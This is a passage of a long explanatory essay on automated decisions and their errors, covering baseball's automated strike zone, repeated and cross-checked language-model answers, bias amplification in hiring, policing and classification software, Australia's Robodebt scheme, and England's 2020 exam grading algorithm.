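Some observers avoid the problem by treating the system's output as the definition of a strike, much as the bails define a hit wicket in cricket. UmpScorecards, a site that rates umpires, takes this view in *Automated Balls and Strikes* and drops the tolerance it used to allow. It estimates that this change alone adds about 1.5 wrong calls per 100 pitches. The increase comes from counting some doubtful calls as mistakes, not from umpires becoming less accurate.

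A challenge can also fail because of a blunder. On 30 May 2026, an Athletics batter challenged a strike call against the New York Yankees. The system's operator told the umpires the call was confirmed, and the team lost the challenge. The replay showed the pitch was 0.8 inches too low, according to ESPN's *Athletics get wrong end of ABS gaffe against Yankees* (2026). The team's manager saw this on a tablet in the dugout after the inning, but the umpires could not see the tablet and would not restore the challenge.

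The league's rules return a challenge if the cameras fail to track the pitch. They protected the team less when the tracking worked but somebody passed on the wrong answer, because the umpires did not know about the mistake. If the replay graphic had gone directly to the umpires, they could have noticed it.

MLB's older video reviews, which cover decisions such as whether a runner was safe, can end without a clear answer. Officials watch the footage and overturn a call only on clear and convincing evidence. In 2026 they overturned 52.9% of the 1,294 calls that teams challenged, confirmed 18.8%, and let 28.4% stand because the footage was inconclusive. A review took 85 seconds on average. The pitch-tracking system is much faster, partly because it never returns "unclear" as a result.

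### Errors that nobody contests

Players challenge the calls they doubt, as in tennis, so the 54% success rate is much higher than umpires' overall error rate. FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* puts umpires' accuracy in 2025 at 92.8%, and an Associated Press explainer puts it at roughly 94%.

Those figures allow a rough estimate of the share of umpires' mistakes that challenges corrected. In MLB's 2025 trial, the 4.1 challenges a game were 2.6% of the pitches that umpires had to call, which implies about 158 such pitches a game. If umpires got between 6% and 7.2% of them wrong, they made about 9 to 11 mistakes a game. Challenges overturned 2.3 calls a game in 2026, or perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the mistakes. The corrected calls probably mattered more than average, since players save challenges for important moments.

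Some mistakes stood because the player's team had no challenges left. In June, Freddie Freeman of the Los Angeles Dodgers was called out on a pitch he believed was a ball, but his teammate Andy Pages had just used the team's last challenge on a clear strike. Freeman had the best challenge success rate of the Dodgers' regular players and challenged only seven pitches all season. The team's manager later barred Pages from challenging pitches.

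Other wrong calls stood because nobody challenged them. The Los Angeles Times describes how Mookie Betts struck out in a playoff game on a pitch clearly outside the zone, stared at the umpire and walked off without tapping his helmet to challenge the call. Tampa Bay's Yandy Díaz came to bat 686 times during the season and never challenged. Up to mid-June, teams made no challenges in 9.3% of their games.

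In baseball, a wrong strike hurts the batter and a wrong ball hurts the pitcher, so both sides have a reason to challenge, and their challenges can reveal errors in both directions. Appeals against a benefits agency's decisions reveal errors in only one direction. A claimant whose payment stops may appeal, but someone who receives a fraudulent payment will not report it. Even among people who wrongly lose a payment, those with time, confidence and good records are more likely to appeal. If the agency used appeals to measure its accuracy, it would miss the fraudulent payments and the wrongly stopped payments that nobody appealed.

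### Asking a language model again

Asking a language model the same question again runs the same evidence through the same system, but the answer can differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Taking the most common of several answers can remove some of this random error. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested this on school mathematics problems in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Google's PaLM model solved 56.5% of the problems with one attempt each, and 74.4% when the researchers took the most common of 40 answers.

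Current models make far fewer mistakes on easy questions, but their answers still vary. Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, developed from questions that some model had got wrong. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When models had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%.

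If the models got the same questions wrong however they were worded, the two figures would be the same. The gap of about 11 points therefore comes from questions that the models answered correctly only some of the time. A user who asked several times, in slightly different words, might notice those mistakes. This inconsistency is a risk for anyone who relies on a single answer in an automated process that runs thousands of times a day.

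Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with mistakes on text. This would be expected if the model misreads the picture at the start, because further reasoning then works from the same misreading. A line judge who hadn't seen the ball properly would have the same problem if he only thought harder about the call.

A different model may be less independent than it seems, even if another company built it, perhaps with other data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more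 errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

The 60% figure describes which wrong answer the models choose. It does not by itself show how often they fail on the same question, which also matters for a vote. If three models each give a different wrong answer, the user can at least see from the disagreement that something may be wrong. If two of the three models give the same wrong answer, they outvote the third even when it is right.

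Shared errors also weaken the common practice of having one model check another's work. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as models became more capable.

More independence usually comes from a different kind of evidence. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a model try to repair faults in real software and ran tests on each attempt. The model fixed 15.9% of the faults when given one attempt at each, and 56% at least once when given 250. The tests identified the working repairs without relying on the model's own assessment of its work. On mathematics problems without such a test, the researchers had to choose answers by majority vote or with a scoring model,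 and the gains levelled off after a few hundred attempts, even though correct answers kept appearing.

Suppose a benefits agency's software reads a faded receipt as £900 instead of £300. Running the same model ten times might produce £900 every time, and a second company's model might well produce the same reading. Calling the shop that issued the receipt would provide a check that doesn't depend on the faded ink.

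## How automation reproduces and enlarges a bias

Organisations often automate a decision by training software on their staff's past decisions. If the staff were biased, meaning that their systematic errors fell on one group of people or type of case, the software will usually learn the bias. It can also become more biased than the staff, because thresholds, deferral rules and gaps in the records can turn a slight tendency into a large one.

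### Learning from past decisions

Software that ranks job applicants needs examples of good ones, and often the only examples an employer has are the people it has already hired. The software looks for features that those people share. If managers preferred men, it will favour features more common among men, such as certain hobbies or earlier jobs, even if no application states the person's sex. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) gives the hiring tools of Amazon and other companies as examples, and adds that such a tool's choices become training data for its later versions.

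The bias a hiring tool has copied is hard to measure because nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, avoided this problem by using a task with correct answers. Fifty people each looked at 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

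The researchers then trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on those 5,000 answers. It classified 65% of new sets as "more sad". When they trained the same network on the correct answers instead, it was right 96% of the time and had almost no bias. The bias therefore came from the participants' answers, and the network made it about five times as large.

### How a threshold enlarges a slight tendency

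Suppose officials at a benefits agency refuse 60% of a certain type of borderline claim, and nothing in the files shows which ones they will refuse. Software that always predicts refusal will match the officials' decisions 60% of the time, while software that refuses 60% of the claims at random will match those decisions only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Software trained to match the officials as often as possible therefore learns to refuse every claim of this type, including the 40% that officials would have paid.

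Automation can enlarge a gap between groups. If officials refuse 60% of borderline claims from self-employed people and 45% of those from employees, the gap is 15 percentage points. Software that predicts the more likely decision for each group refuses all borderline claims from the self-employed and none from employees, which widens the gap to 100 points.

The software's estimates of 60% and 45% may be perfectly calibrated. The gap widens only when the agency uses a 50% threshold to turn them into decisions. A 70% threshold would close this gap by paying everyone, but it would open one between any groups whose refusal rates fall on either side of 70%.

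The 60% is only the rate at which officials refuse such claims, and it may reflect habit or disagreement among them as much as the claims' merits. Refusing all the claims might be defensible if 60% were the chance that a claim was invalid.

Glickman and Sharot suspected that the network in their experiment enlarged the bias because its training answers were inconsistent. To test this, they trained the network on four sets of answers and measured how far each set, and the network's resulting answers, tilted towards "more sad".

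| Training answers | Share that were correct | Tilt in the training answers | Tilt in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct answers with a few switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers with a slight tilt | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

A tilt of 50 points means the network answered "more sad" every time. The random training answers had no connection with the faces, so the network could do no better than always choose the more common answer. When the training answers were nearly all correct, the network could predict them well from the faces, and the tilt stayed at 3 points.

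Random error in training data can therefore enlarge a systematic error instead of averaging out. The risk is greater in an agency whose slightly biased officials often disagree, as the federal judges did in the sentencing study, than in one whose officials have the same bias but decide consistently.

### Leaving out the uncertain cases

Software that hands its least confident cases to a person usually becomes more accurate on the rest. But it may improve mainly for groups on which it was already accurate. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports this pattern in five datasets of photographs, X-rays and texts.

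In each collection, software could take a shortcut that worked for most cases. One task was to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so software can learn to look for the tube instead. It then tends to miss patients with fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed or treated yet. A higher confidence threshold does little for these patients if the missing tube makes the software confident that they are healthy.

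In another task, software judged whether one sentence followed from another. Jones and colleagues raised the confidence threshold until the software answered only half the cases. Accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 65% to 75%, but in the next-worst group it rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. When software judged hair colour in celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the threshold rose. The other three datasets gave mixed results for the worst group. Average accuracy rose in all five, so an organisation that looked only at the average would have seen an improvement every time.

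The researchers explain this with a quantity called the margin. When the software's answer is right, the margin equals its confidence, and when the answer is wrong, the margin is the negative of that confidence. Confidence here starts at zero, for a pure guess, and has no upper limit. Suppose the margins in each of three groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the software answers only when its confidence is at least 1.

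| Average margin in the group | Accuracy when the software answers everything | Accuracy when it answers only confident cases | Share of cases it then answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 65% | 33% |
| −0.2 | 42% | 35% | 33% |

The gap between the top two groups grows from 26 points to 31. In the bottom group, most of the software's confident answers are wrong, so leaving out the doubtful ones lowers its accuracy. The software also answers fewer cases from the two weaker groups, whose members would more often have to wait for a person.

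Jones and colleagues found that the problem largely disappeared if the software was about equally accurate for every group before it left any cases out. They trained it with a method that gives extra weight to groups with high error rates, and a higher threshold then improved accuracy in every group. The method requires a record of which group each training example belongs to, which many organisations do not keep.

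### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bank finds out whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it makes the loan. If its software wrongly rates people from one district as bad risks, the bank refuses them and never learns that most would have repaid. Its records then contain nothing that contradicts the software, so training a new version on those records leaves the error in place.

In policing, the error can grow. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, and a patrol finds two offences a day wherever it goes. By chance, the records start with 12 offences in the northern district and 10 in the southern one. If software sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded crime, the patrol goes north every day. After 30 days the records show 72 offences in the north and still 10 in the south.

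*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) proves in a mathematical model that a feedback loop between patrols and crime predictions can keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rates. Crimes reported by the public weaken the loop, because residents can report them in places without patrols, but do not remove it as long as the software also counts what the patrols find.

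Ensign and colleagues also show that police can stop the loop by correcting the software's input data, without changing the software. In the example, police could send some patrols to each district and record the offences found per patrol. Both districts would then show two offences per patrol each day, and the north's initial lead of two offences would no longer matter.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac studied the program PredPol and found that it marked predominantly Black neighbourhoods as crime hotspots, according to *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender*. Arrests there could then become data for its next predictions. Crime rates may also differ between neighbourhoods, but arrest records alone cannot show how much of a difference in arrests comes from crime and how much from where police looked.

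### People who learn the software's bias

In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people reproduced the bias of the recommendations they saw. Glickman and Sharot found that a biased system can also change the judgements people make before they see its answer.

The researchers asked 50 new participants to do the faces task alone, and they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. The participants then judged 300 more sets in six blocks. For each set, they gave an initial answer, saw the biased network's answer, and could then change their own. The share of initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last.

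Another group did the same task with answers from other people instead of the network, and their judgements did not shift significantly. The human answers were less biased than the network's, and participants changed their minds in 11% of disagreements with a person, compared with 33% with the network. When the researchers presented the network's answers as another person's, the share of "more sad" answers reached only 55.3% in the last block. Both the size of the bias and the belief that the answers came from an AI therefore affected participants' judgements.

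Another experiment used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from written descriptions. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, and the share who picked a white man rose from 32% before they saw such pictures to 38% afterwards. The share did not rise in a comparison group that saw abstract patterns.

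These experiments measured people's judgements during or soon after exposure, so they don't show how long the effect lasts. A caseworker, though, may see the same software's output every day. If the agency then trains a new version on her decisions, that version will reproduce whatever bias she has picked up.

### One system for everyone

An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can try another. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants, independently. The chance that all five reject a given suitable applicant is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five use the same software, with the same 10% error rate, the chance is one in ten. None of the employers would notice a difference, because each still makes the same number of mistakes.

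Systems can cause most of this harm even if they share only some of their errors. If the five systems all wrongly rejected the same 2% of suitable applicants and made the rest of their mistakes independently, all five would reject about 2% of suitable applicants, 2,000 times as many as if all their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that different companies' language models often make the same mistakes, so buying from different suppliers may not prevent this.

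When an employer's software rejects people because of a meaningless quirk, the harm to each person is limited if other employers may still hire them. But the same quirk can keep them out of work if software across the whole industry shares it. The usual fairness checks may miss this because they compare error rates between groups, such as men and women. Those rates can be equal even when the same individuals, with nothing obvious in common, are rejected every time.

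Human employers also share prejudices, so their mistakes are not independent, and the contrast with automated decisions is smaller than in the example. Still, two managers with the same prejudice will differ in mood, experience and what they notice in an application, while two copies of a program with fixed settings will give the same application the same score.

### Robodebt

Someone who claims a state benefit has no second agency to try, so an error in the agency's method reaches everyone it applies to. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to recover benefits that it believed it had overpaid. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on the conduct of six people involved, describes the method, which worked as follows:

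1. The system took a person's earnings for the year from tax records.
2. It divided them evenly among the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared this average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. Where the average was higher, it asked the person for evidence that the reported figure was right.
5. If the person did not provide it, the department demanded repayment.

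Australian benefits depend on what people earn each fortnight, so averaging a year's earnings gives the wrong figure for anyone whose earnings vary. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would count A$1,000 of unreported earnings in every fortnight she was on benefits. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, she would appear to owe A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all.

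The system overstates her income by A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights and understates it by A$1,000 in each of the other 13, so the errors cancel out over the year. But only the overstatements affect the debt, because she received no benefits while she was working.

The error affected people with casual or seasonal work but would not have affected someone with steady earnings all year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that it particularly affected students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

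The department had compared benefit records with tax records for years. It used large differences to choose about 20,000 files a year for an official to review, according to the royal commission's overview of the scheme, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The official contacted the person and, if necessary, the employer before deciding whether there was a debt. Under Robodebt, the department used the comparison to make that decision. It sent out about 20,000 letters a week and treated the average as proof unless the person could show otherwise.

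The department also applied it to less promising cases. Officials had already reviewed the most suspicious files from the earlier years and had probably recovered most of the money. A smaller share of the remaining files therefore probably contained real overpayments.

Many people could not prove the system wrong. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some letters went to old addresses. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact. By late January 2017, the online system had raised debts from averaged earnings against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with.

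The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some people told the court of serious hardship and anxiety, and one mother said her son had killed himself after a demand for money he did not owe.

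The government later agreed to refund the debts it had collected and cancel the rest. It also paid A$112 million to settle a class action. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the court approved another A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* puts the total cost at A$2.4 billion, which seems to include the cancelled debts as well as payments.

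### Why appeals did not stop it

Many people who challenged a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that using averaged income to raise debts was unlawful, and ruled the same way four more times that year. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the tribunal was not satisfied with debts calculated by averaging in 431 cases and accepted the method in 114. The royal commission found that in those 114 cases the tribunal had not considered the law that might make averaging unlawful.

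Carney told the University of Sydney's *Unraveling robodebt* (2023) that the tribunal dealt with only 0.05% of the unlawful debts. To appeal, people needed to suspect that the calculation was wrong, but the notices did not explain it. Many were also poor, ill or unused to dealing with officials.

Each successful appeal also corrected only one debt, because the department followed the tribunal's instructions in that person's case and went on averaging everyone else's income. It could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, but the rulings there would have been public. It did not appeal Carney's rulings or similar ones that followed, so they stayed private, and later claimants and their lawyers could not learn from them.

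The first challenge in the Federal Court also nearly ended without a ruling on averaging. In 2019, government lawyers advised the department that averaging could not establish the debt of the woman who had brought the case. The department then recalculated her debt as zero, which could have ended the case. A second person's case led to a court declaration in November 2019 that averaged income alone could not prove a debt, and the government stopped relying on it.

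Other checks had failed too. Lawyers at the social services department warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, but the cabinet proposal did not mention averaging. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017 and concluded that its rules matched the legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled that investigation and that another had misled colleagues preparing the proposal in 2015. It cleared the other four people of corrupt conduct.

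A better system for counting appeals would have made the pattern harder to ignore, but it would not have been enough by itself, because some officials had reasons not to look. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the department track important tribunal rulings, that the tribunal's successor publish them, and that the government make the rules behind automated decisions available to independent experts. It also proposed a body with the power to audit such decisions.

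In 2026 the Ombudsman criticised another Australian system, which recommends how much support older people should get at home. Assessors enter the information but cannot change the result, even if they think it is clinically wrong, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which summarises a report in The Guardian. The agency had not carried out the royal commission's recommendations on transparency.

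### When automation reduces a bias

Software can also be less biased than the people it replaces. In the faces experiment, participants were right 63% of the time and tilted towards "more sad" by 3 points. The network trained on correct answers was right 96% of the time and tilted by only 1 point.

Accurate software can also improve people's own judgement. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots on a screen were travelling to the right. Working with a program that always gave the correct figure reduced their own average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Working with one that gave figures about 25 points too high increased their bias from 0.6 points to 2.7. By the researchers' measures, the two programs influenced people equally, but participants believed the accurate one had influenced them more. People may therefore not notice which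 kind of program they are learning from.

The researchers could build accurate programs because they knew the correct answers. A benefits agency would need training data from a better source than its officials' past decisions. Suppose investigators thoroughly checked a random sample of borderline claims and found that 30% of employees' claims and 30% of self-employed people's claims were invalid. Software trained on those findings would have no basis for treating the two groups differently, even if officials had been refusing 45% of one and 60% of the other. The sample would have to include claims that the agency normally pays or refuses without checking, or its records would have the same gap as the bank's.

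People also have to accept an AI's advice when it is right, but the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study often overrode even the AI that ignored gender and nationality.

Even without better data, software can stop a claimant's result from depending on which official handles the case. This helps if the shared rule is at least as good as the officials' average judgement. If the rule is wrong, as with Robodebt, the software makes the same bad decision for everybody, including claimants whose cases an official would have decided correctly.

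A single rule is at least quick to correct. When the government stopped relying on averaging in November 2019, the change applied to everyone at once, whereas retraining thousands of officials might have taken years. But by then the scheme had been running for more than four years, and lawyers had pointed out the error before the scheme began.

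## Whether to keep the systematic tendencies of human judges

When a machine takes over from human officials, its designers have to decide whether to correct the officials' systematic tendencies or copy them. Hardly anyone would defend keeping Robodebt's averaging, but other systematic errors are harder to judge because people have built a game or an institution around them.

Collins and Evans argue that automated systems should copy the systematic tendencies of human judges, at least in sport. Under their "Automated Decision Principle", designers should "reproduce human systematic error while minimizing random error", explain what they have done, and attach confidence levels to the machine's rulings. Sports bodies usually want a device that is more accurate than the officials, which means removing both kinds of error.

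### The case for copying

Collins and Evans start from three rules of thumb: the cure should not be worse than the disease, the game with technology should stay close to the game without it, and spectators should not be disappointed. Their argument can be set out in steps:

1. Officials' established tendencies are part of the game, even where they depart from the written rules.
2. Players plan around these tendencies, and spectators expect them.
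3. Removing them would change the game, and only at the top level, where the devices are in use.
4. Nobody plans around random errors, such as a line judge's lapse of attention.
5. Devices should therefore remove the random errors and keep the tendencies.

Collins and Evans's main example is the skidding ball, which touches the line but looks out. Suppose Nadal's shot in the 2007 final was one of these and really was 1 mm in. If all human judges would call such a ball out, then players had been losing points on these shots for as long as people had judged them by eye. Collins and Evans conclude that Hawk-Eye should have called Nadal's shot out too.

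Designers could copy this tendency by having the system call a ball out if it touched only a strip along the outer edge of the line. The strip would have to be wider for a hard drive than for a lob, which skids less. Collins and Evans suggest using high-speed cameras to measure, at various ball speeds, how often line judges call a ball out when it has just touched the line. They argue that without such a strip, players and umpires would be less sure when to stop a rally, because a ball that looked out might be in.

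Cricket umpires tend to favour the batter in leg-before decisions. Collins and Evans report a fear that taking Hawk-Eye's projections literally would get so many more batters out that matches would become much shorter and the sport would lose money. They had no figures to test this. Hawkins had said that one in five of umpires' "out" decisions was wrong. If so, correcting those errors would reduce the number of batters given out.

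Their solution is the smaller, virtual wicket mentioned earlier. The real wicket is 229 mm wide and the ball about 72 mm, so the ball touches the wicket whenever its centre passes through a band 301 mm wide. Trimming 36 mm from each side of the virtual wicket would narrow this band to 229 mm. If projected hits were spread evenly across the original band, nearly a quarter of them would no longer count. Collins and Evans leave the size to cricket's authorities, but recommend studying umpires' decisions first.

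### Justice and continuity

Collins later based the argument on justice, which means correcting the mistakes that viewers can see, and on continuity between the professional and amateur games. Television replays had given viewers a better view than the referee's and made them feel cheated by mistakes they would once have missed. In his view, calling a skidding ball "out" satisfies both values because the ball looks out to everyone at every level of the game. In *Bad call* (2016), Cardiff University's announcement of a book by Collins, Evans and Christopher Higgins, Evans says that what matters in sport is "what is seen by the human eye".

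Collins applied the same reasoning to a football match between Manchester City and Liverpool in January 2019. A City player cleared the ball from the goal line, and goal-line technology showed that it was about 11 mm short of crossing completely, so Liverpool did not get a goal. Collins, who disclosed that he supports Liverpool, argued that anyone watching the replay would have given the goal.

This example shows a drawback of Collins's idea of justice. The technology's stated average error was 3.6 mm. On the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for tennis, an 11 mm margin gives more than 99% confidence that the ball had not crossed. Under his approach, City would have conceded a goal that was almost certainly invalid, and their supporters would have had a grievance once they learned of the measurement.

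Which calls viewers see as unjust also depends on what broadcasters show them. If broadcasters showed high-speed film of a skidding ball touching the line, viewers would see an "out" call as the mistake.

### Weak points in the argument

A long-standing tendency is not necessarily part of the game. Line judges who called skidding balls out were trying to apply the rule that a ball touching the line is in, but they could not see the contact. Cricket umpires, by contrast, deliberately favoured the batter.

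Players can rely only on what they know about. Batters knew that an umpire would hesitate to give them out if they stepped well forward, and could play accordingly. Tennis players relied on how a ball looked, even if they had never heard of the skid. But someone who loses out because of an official's hidden prejudice cannot plan around it, and those who gain from it have no good claim to keep the advantage.

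Collins and Evans are right that removing a tendency can change a sport and separate its top level from the rest. But players and governing bodies can agree to such a change. Most top-level tennis now uses live line calling, while amateurs still judge the ball by eye, and both groups recognise the game as tennis. The separation is a drawback, but it doesn't always outweigh the gain in accuracy.

The principle also becomes unclear when officials disagree. If skidding balls land in but line judges call 60% of them out, a device that copied the majority would call them all out, and accuracy on these balls would fall from 40% to zero. Software trained on officials' decisions can likewise turn a 60% refusal rate into 100%. To keep the 60% rate, the device would have to choose at random, which is the kind of error designers should remove under the principle. The principle works best when nearly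 all officials make the same mistake. Collins and Evans assume this about the skidding ball based on Hawk-Eye's explanation, without measurements of line judges' calls.

### Baseball's strike zone

MLB had to decide which of human umpires' tendencies to keep when it designed baseball's automated strike zone. The rulebook, which Defector quotes, defines the zone as the area over home plate from the hollow below the batter's kneecap to halfway between his shoulders and the top of his trousers, measured in the stance he takes to swing. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball passes through any part of the zone.

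The rulebook strike zone is a rectangle when seen from the front, but the zone umpires call tends to be oval, according to the Associated Press. An oval that just touched all four sides of a rectangle would leave out about 21% of its area, all at the corners. A device that followed the Automated Decision Principle would also call an oval, but MLB chose a rectangle.

The league then changed the rectangle's dimensions during minor-league trials. The system sets the top and bottom as percentages of the batter's height.

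| Edge of the zone | Early trials | 2026 season | Change for a batter six feet tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 19 inches | 17 inches | 2 inches narrower |
| Top | 51% of height | 53.5% of height | 1.8 inches higher |
| Bottom | 28% of height, then 27% | 27% of height | 0.7 inches lower |

The narrower zone matched the width of home plate. It led to more walks, which send the batter to first base after four balls, but changed strikeout rates only slightly. Pitchers complained that the top of the zone was too low, and the league raised it in 2024. For a six-foot batter, the zone now covers about 324 square inches, compared with 328 when it was 19 inches wide and ran from 27% to 51% of his height. It is now taller and narrower. More accurate cameras could not have settled these choices, because the choices were about how hard the game should be for pitchers and batters.

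In an early trial, players and fans also objected when the system called strikes on curving pitches that dropped out of the zone. The current system checks the ball's position only above the middle of the plate. A pitch that clips the front of the zone and then drops below it therefore counts as a ball, though it is a strike under the written rule. This change brings the automated zone closer to what many people thought they saw.

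The automated zone also has systematic errors if the rulebook is the standard. It doesn't depend on the batter's stance, so crouching no longer lowers the top of the zone. Two batters of the same height get the same zone even if one has much longer legs. Height matters more than before, because an extra inch raises the top of the zone by about half an inch and the bottom by about a quarter of an inch. The league therefore measured every player without shoes, and did so between 10 a.m. and noon because people get shorter during the day. More than half the hitters on the 2026 opening-day rosters were listed at least an inch shorter than before.

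The game changed, as Collins and Evans would have expected. Early in the 2026 season, 9.9% of turns at bat ended in a walk, up from the usual 8% to 9%, and batters swung at fewer pitches. The new system is a likely cause, but early-season figures alone cannot prove it.

Many of those affected had wanted only a partial change. In a 2024 league poll, 61% of players and other team staff preferred the challenge system, 28% wanted no automated system, and 11% wanted the cameras to make every call. Among fans, the figures were 47%, 30% and 23%. Players challenge only about four calls a game, so umpires' habits still affect most calls.

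### Which tendencies deserve to survive

Designers deciding whether to copy a human tendency can ask whether the people it affects know about it, whether it has a reason that still applies once a machine makes the measurement, and whether it treats everyone the same way. People who know about a tendency can plan for it and object to it. Requiring a reason rules out mistakes that persist only out of habit, and requiring equal treatment rules out bias.

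The batter's advantage in cricket does well on two of these. Players have long known about it, and both teams bat, although it is harder on specialist bowlers than on specialist batters. It was traditionally justified by doubt about where the ball was going, so the margin, like a guard band, should shrink as tracking improves. Cricket's authorities might want a wide margin for another reason, such as longer matches, but they would have to defend it on those grounds.

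In baseball, umpires' strike zones shift with the count, the number of balls and strikes the batter has so far. Defector describes umpires' lean towards calling a ball when the batter has two strikes and no balls, and a strike when he has three balls and no strikes, as accepted wisdom. Both teams bat and pitch, so the habit can help or hurt either team.

There may also have been a good reason for it. A pitcher who is one ball away from a walk will usually aim for the zone. Suppose an umpire can't tell whether a pitch caught the edge, and 60% of such pitches in this situation are strikes. He will be right more often by calling them all strikes than by guessing. But a camera that measures the pitch makes most of this guesswork unnecessary. The league could still decide that a shifting zone makes for closer contests, and it would then need to write the shift into the rules.

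The challenge system has also made the habit affect teams less equally. In April 2026, Philadelphia's Kyle Schwarber had three balls and no strikes when the umpire called a strike on a pitch above the zone. Schwarber challenged, won a walk, and later scored the winning run. A batter whose team had used up its challenges would have had to accept the strike.

Favouring famous players is harder to defend. In South Korea's top league, cameras have called every pitch since 2024. Researchers found that star hitters then struck out more and walked less relative to lower-status hitters, while measures such as raw power did not show the same decline. This suggests that umpires had been giving the stars a smaller strike zone. A player's fame has no bearing on where the ball went, and lower-status hitters could do nothing on a given pitch to get the same treatment.

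The case for keeping systematic tendencies is weakest when judgements vary with race. Suppose umpires called slightly more strikes against batters of one race. Few of those batters could detect the pattern from their own games, and no fact about the pitch would justify it. Announcing the bias would not make it acceptable, because umpires would still be treating people unequally for something they cannot change. A device that reproduced every human systematic error would apply this one to every pitch, much as hiring software can copy managers' prejudices. Collins and Evans discuss only tendencies that affect both sides in a match alike, but their principle as worded is not limited to those.

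### England's exam grades in 2020

Trying to remove a tendency can do harm even when there is good reason to remove it. In March 2020 the British government cancelled England's summer exams because of the coronavirus. Schools instead told the exam boards which grade each pupil would most likely have achieved in each subject, and ranked the pupils from strongest to weakest.

The teachers' grades were generous. Ofqual, the exam regulator, calculated in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) that they would have raised the share of A-level grades at A*, the highest, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. That was understandable, but some schools were more generous than others, so pupils with stricter teachers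 would have lost out.

Ofqual could have lowered all grades by the same amount, but Ofqual's *Reflections on the summer symposium* (2020) ruled out a "blanket adjustment". The exam boards made a separate correction for each subject in each school:

1. They took the grades that the school's pupils had achieved in the subject in recent years.
2. They adjusted this distribution if the current pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than those before them.
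3. They gave out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
4. They adjusted the boundaries between grades nationally to keep results close to those of earlier years.

For the second step, let *c* be the share of the school's past pupils who reached a given grade. Let *p* and *q* be the shares that national results would predict for the past and current pupils from their earlier exams, and *r* the proportion of pupils with earlier results on record, using the lower of the past and current figures. The predicted share is then:

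*c* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

In Ofqual's worked example, 42.7% of past pupils had achieved a B or better. The current pupils had stronger earlier results, which raised the prediction to 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3), or 47.5%. Of the 35 pupils, the top three would get an A*, the next five an A and the next nine a B. The pupil ranked last would fail with a U. The calculation did not use the teachers' grades. Even if all 35 would have passed the exam, the method would have failed one of them because some earlier pupils at the school had failed.

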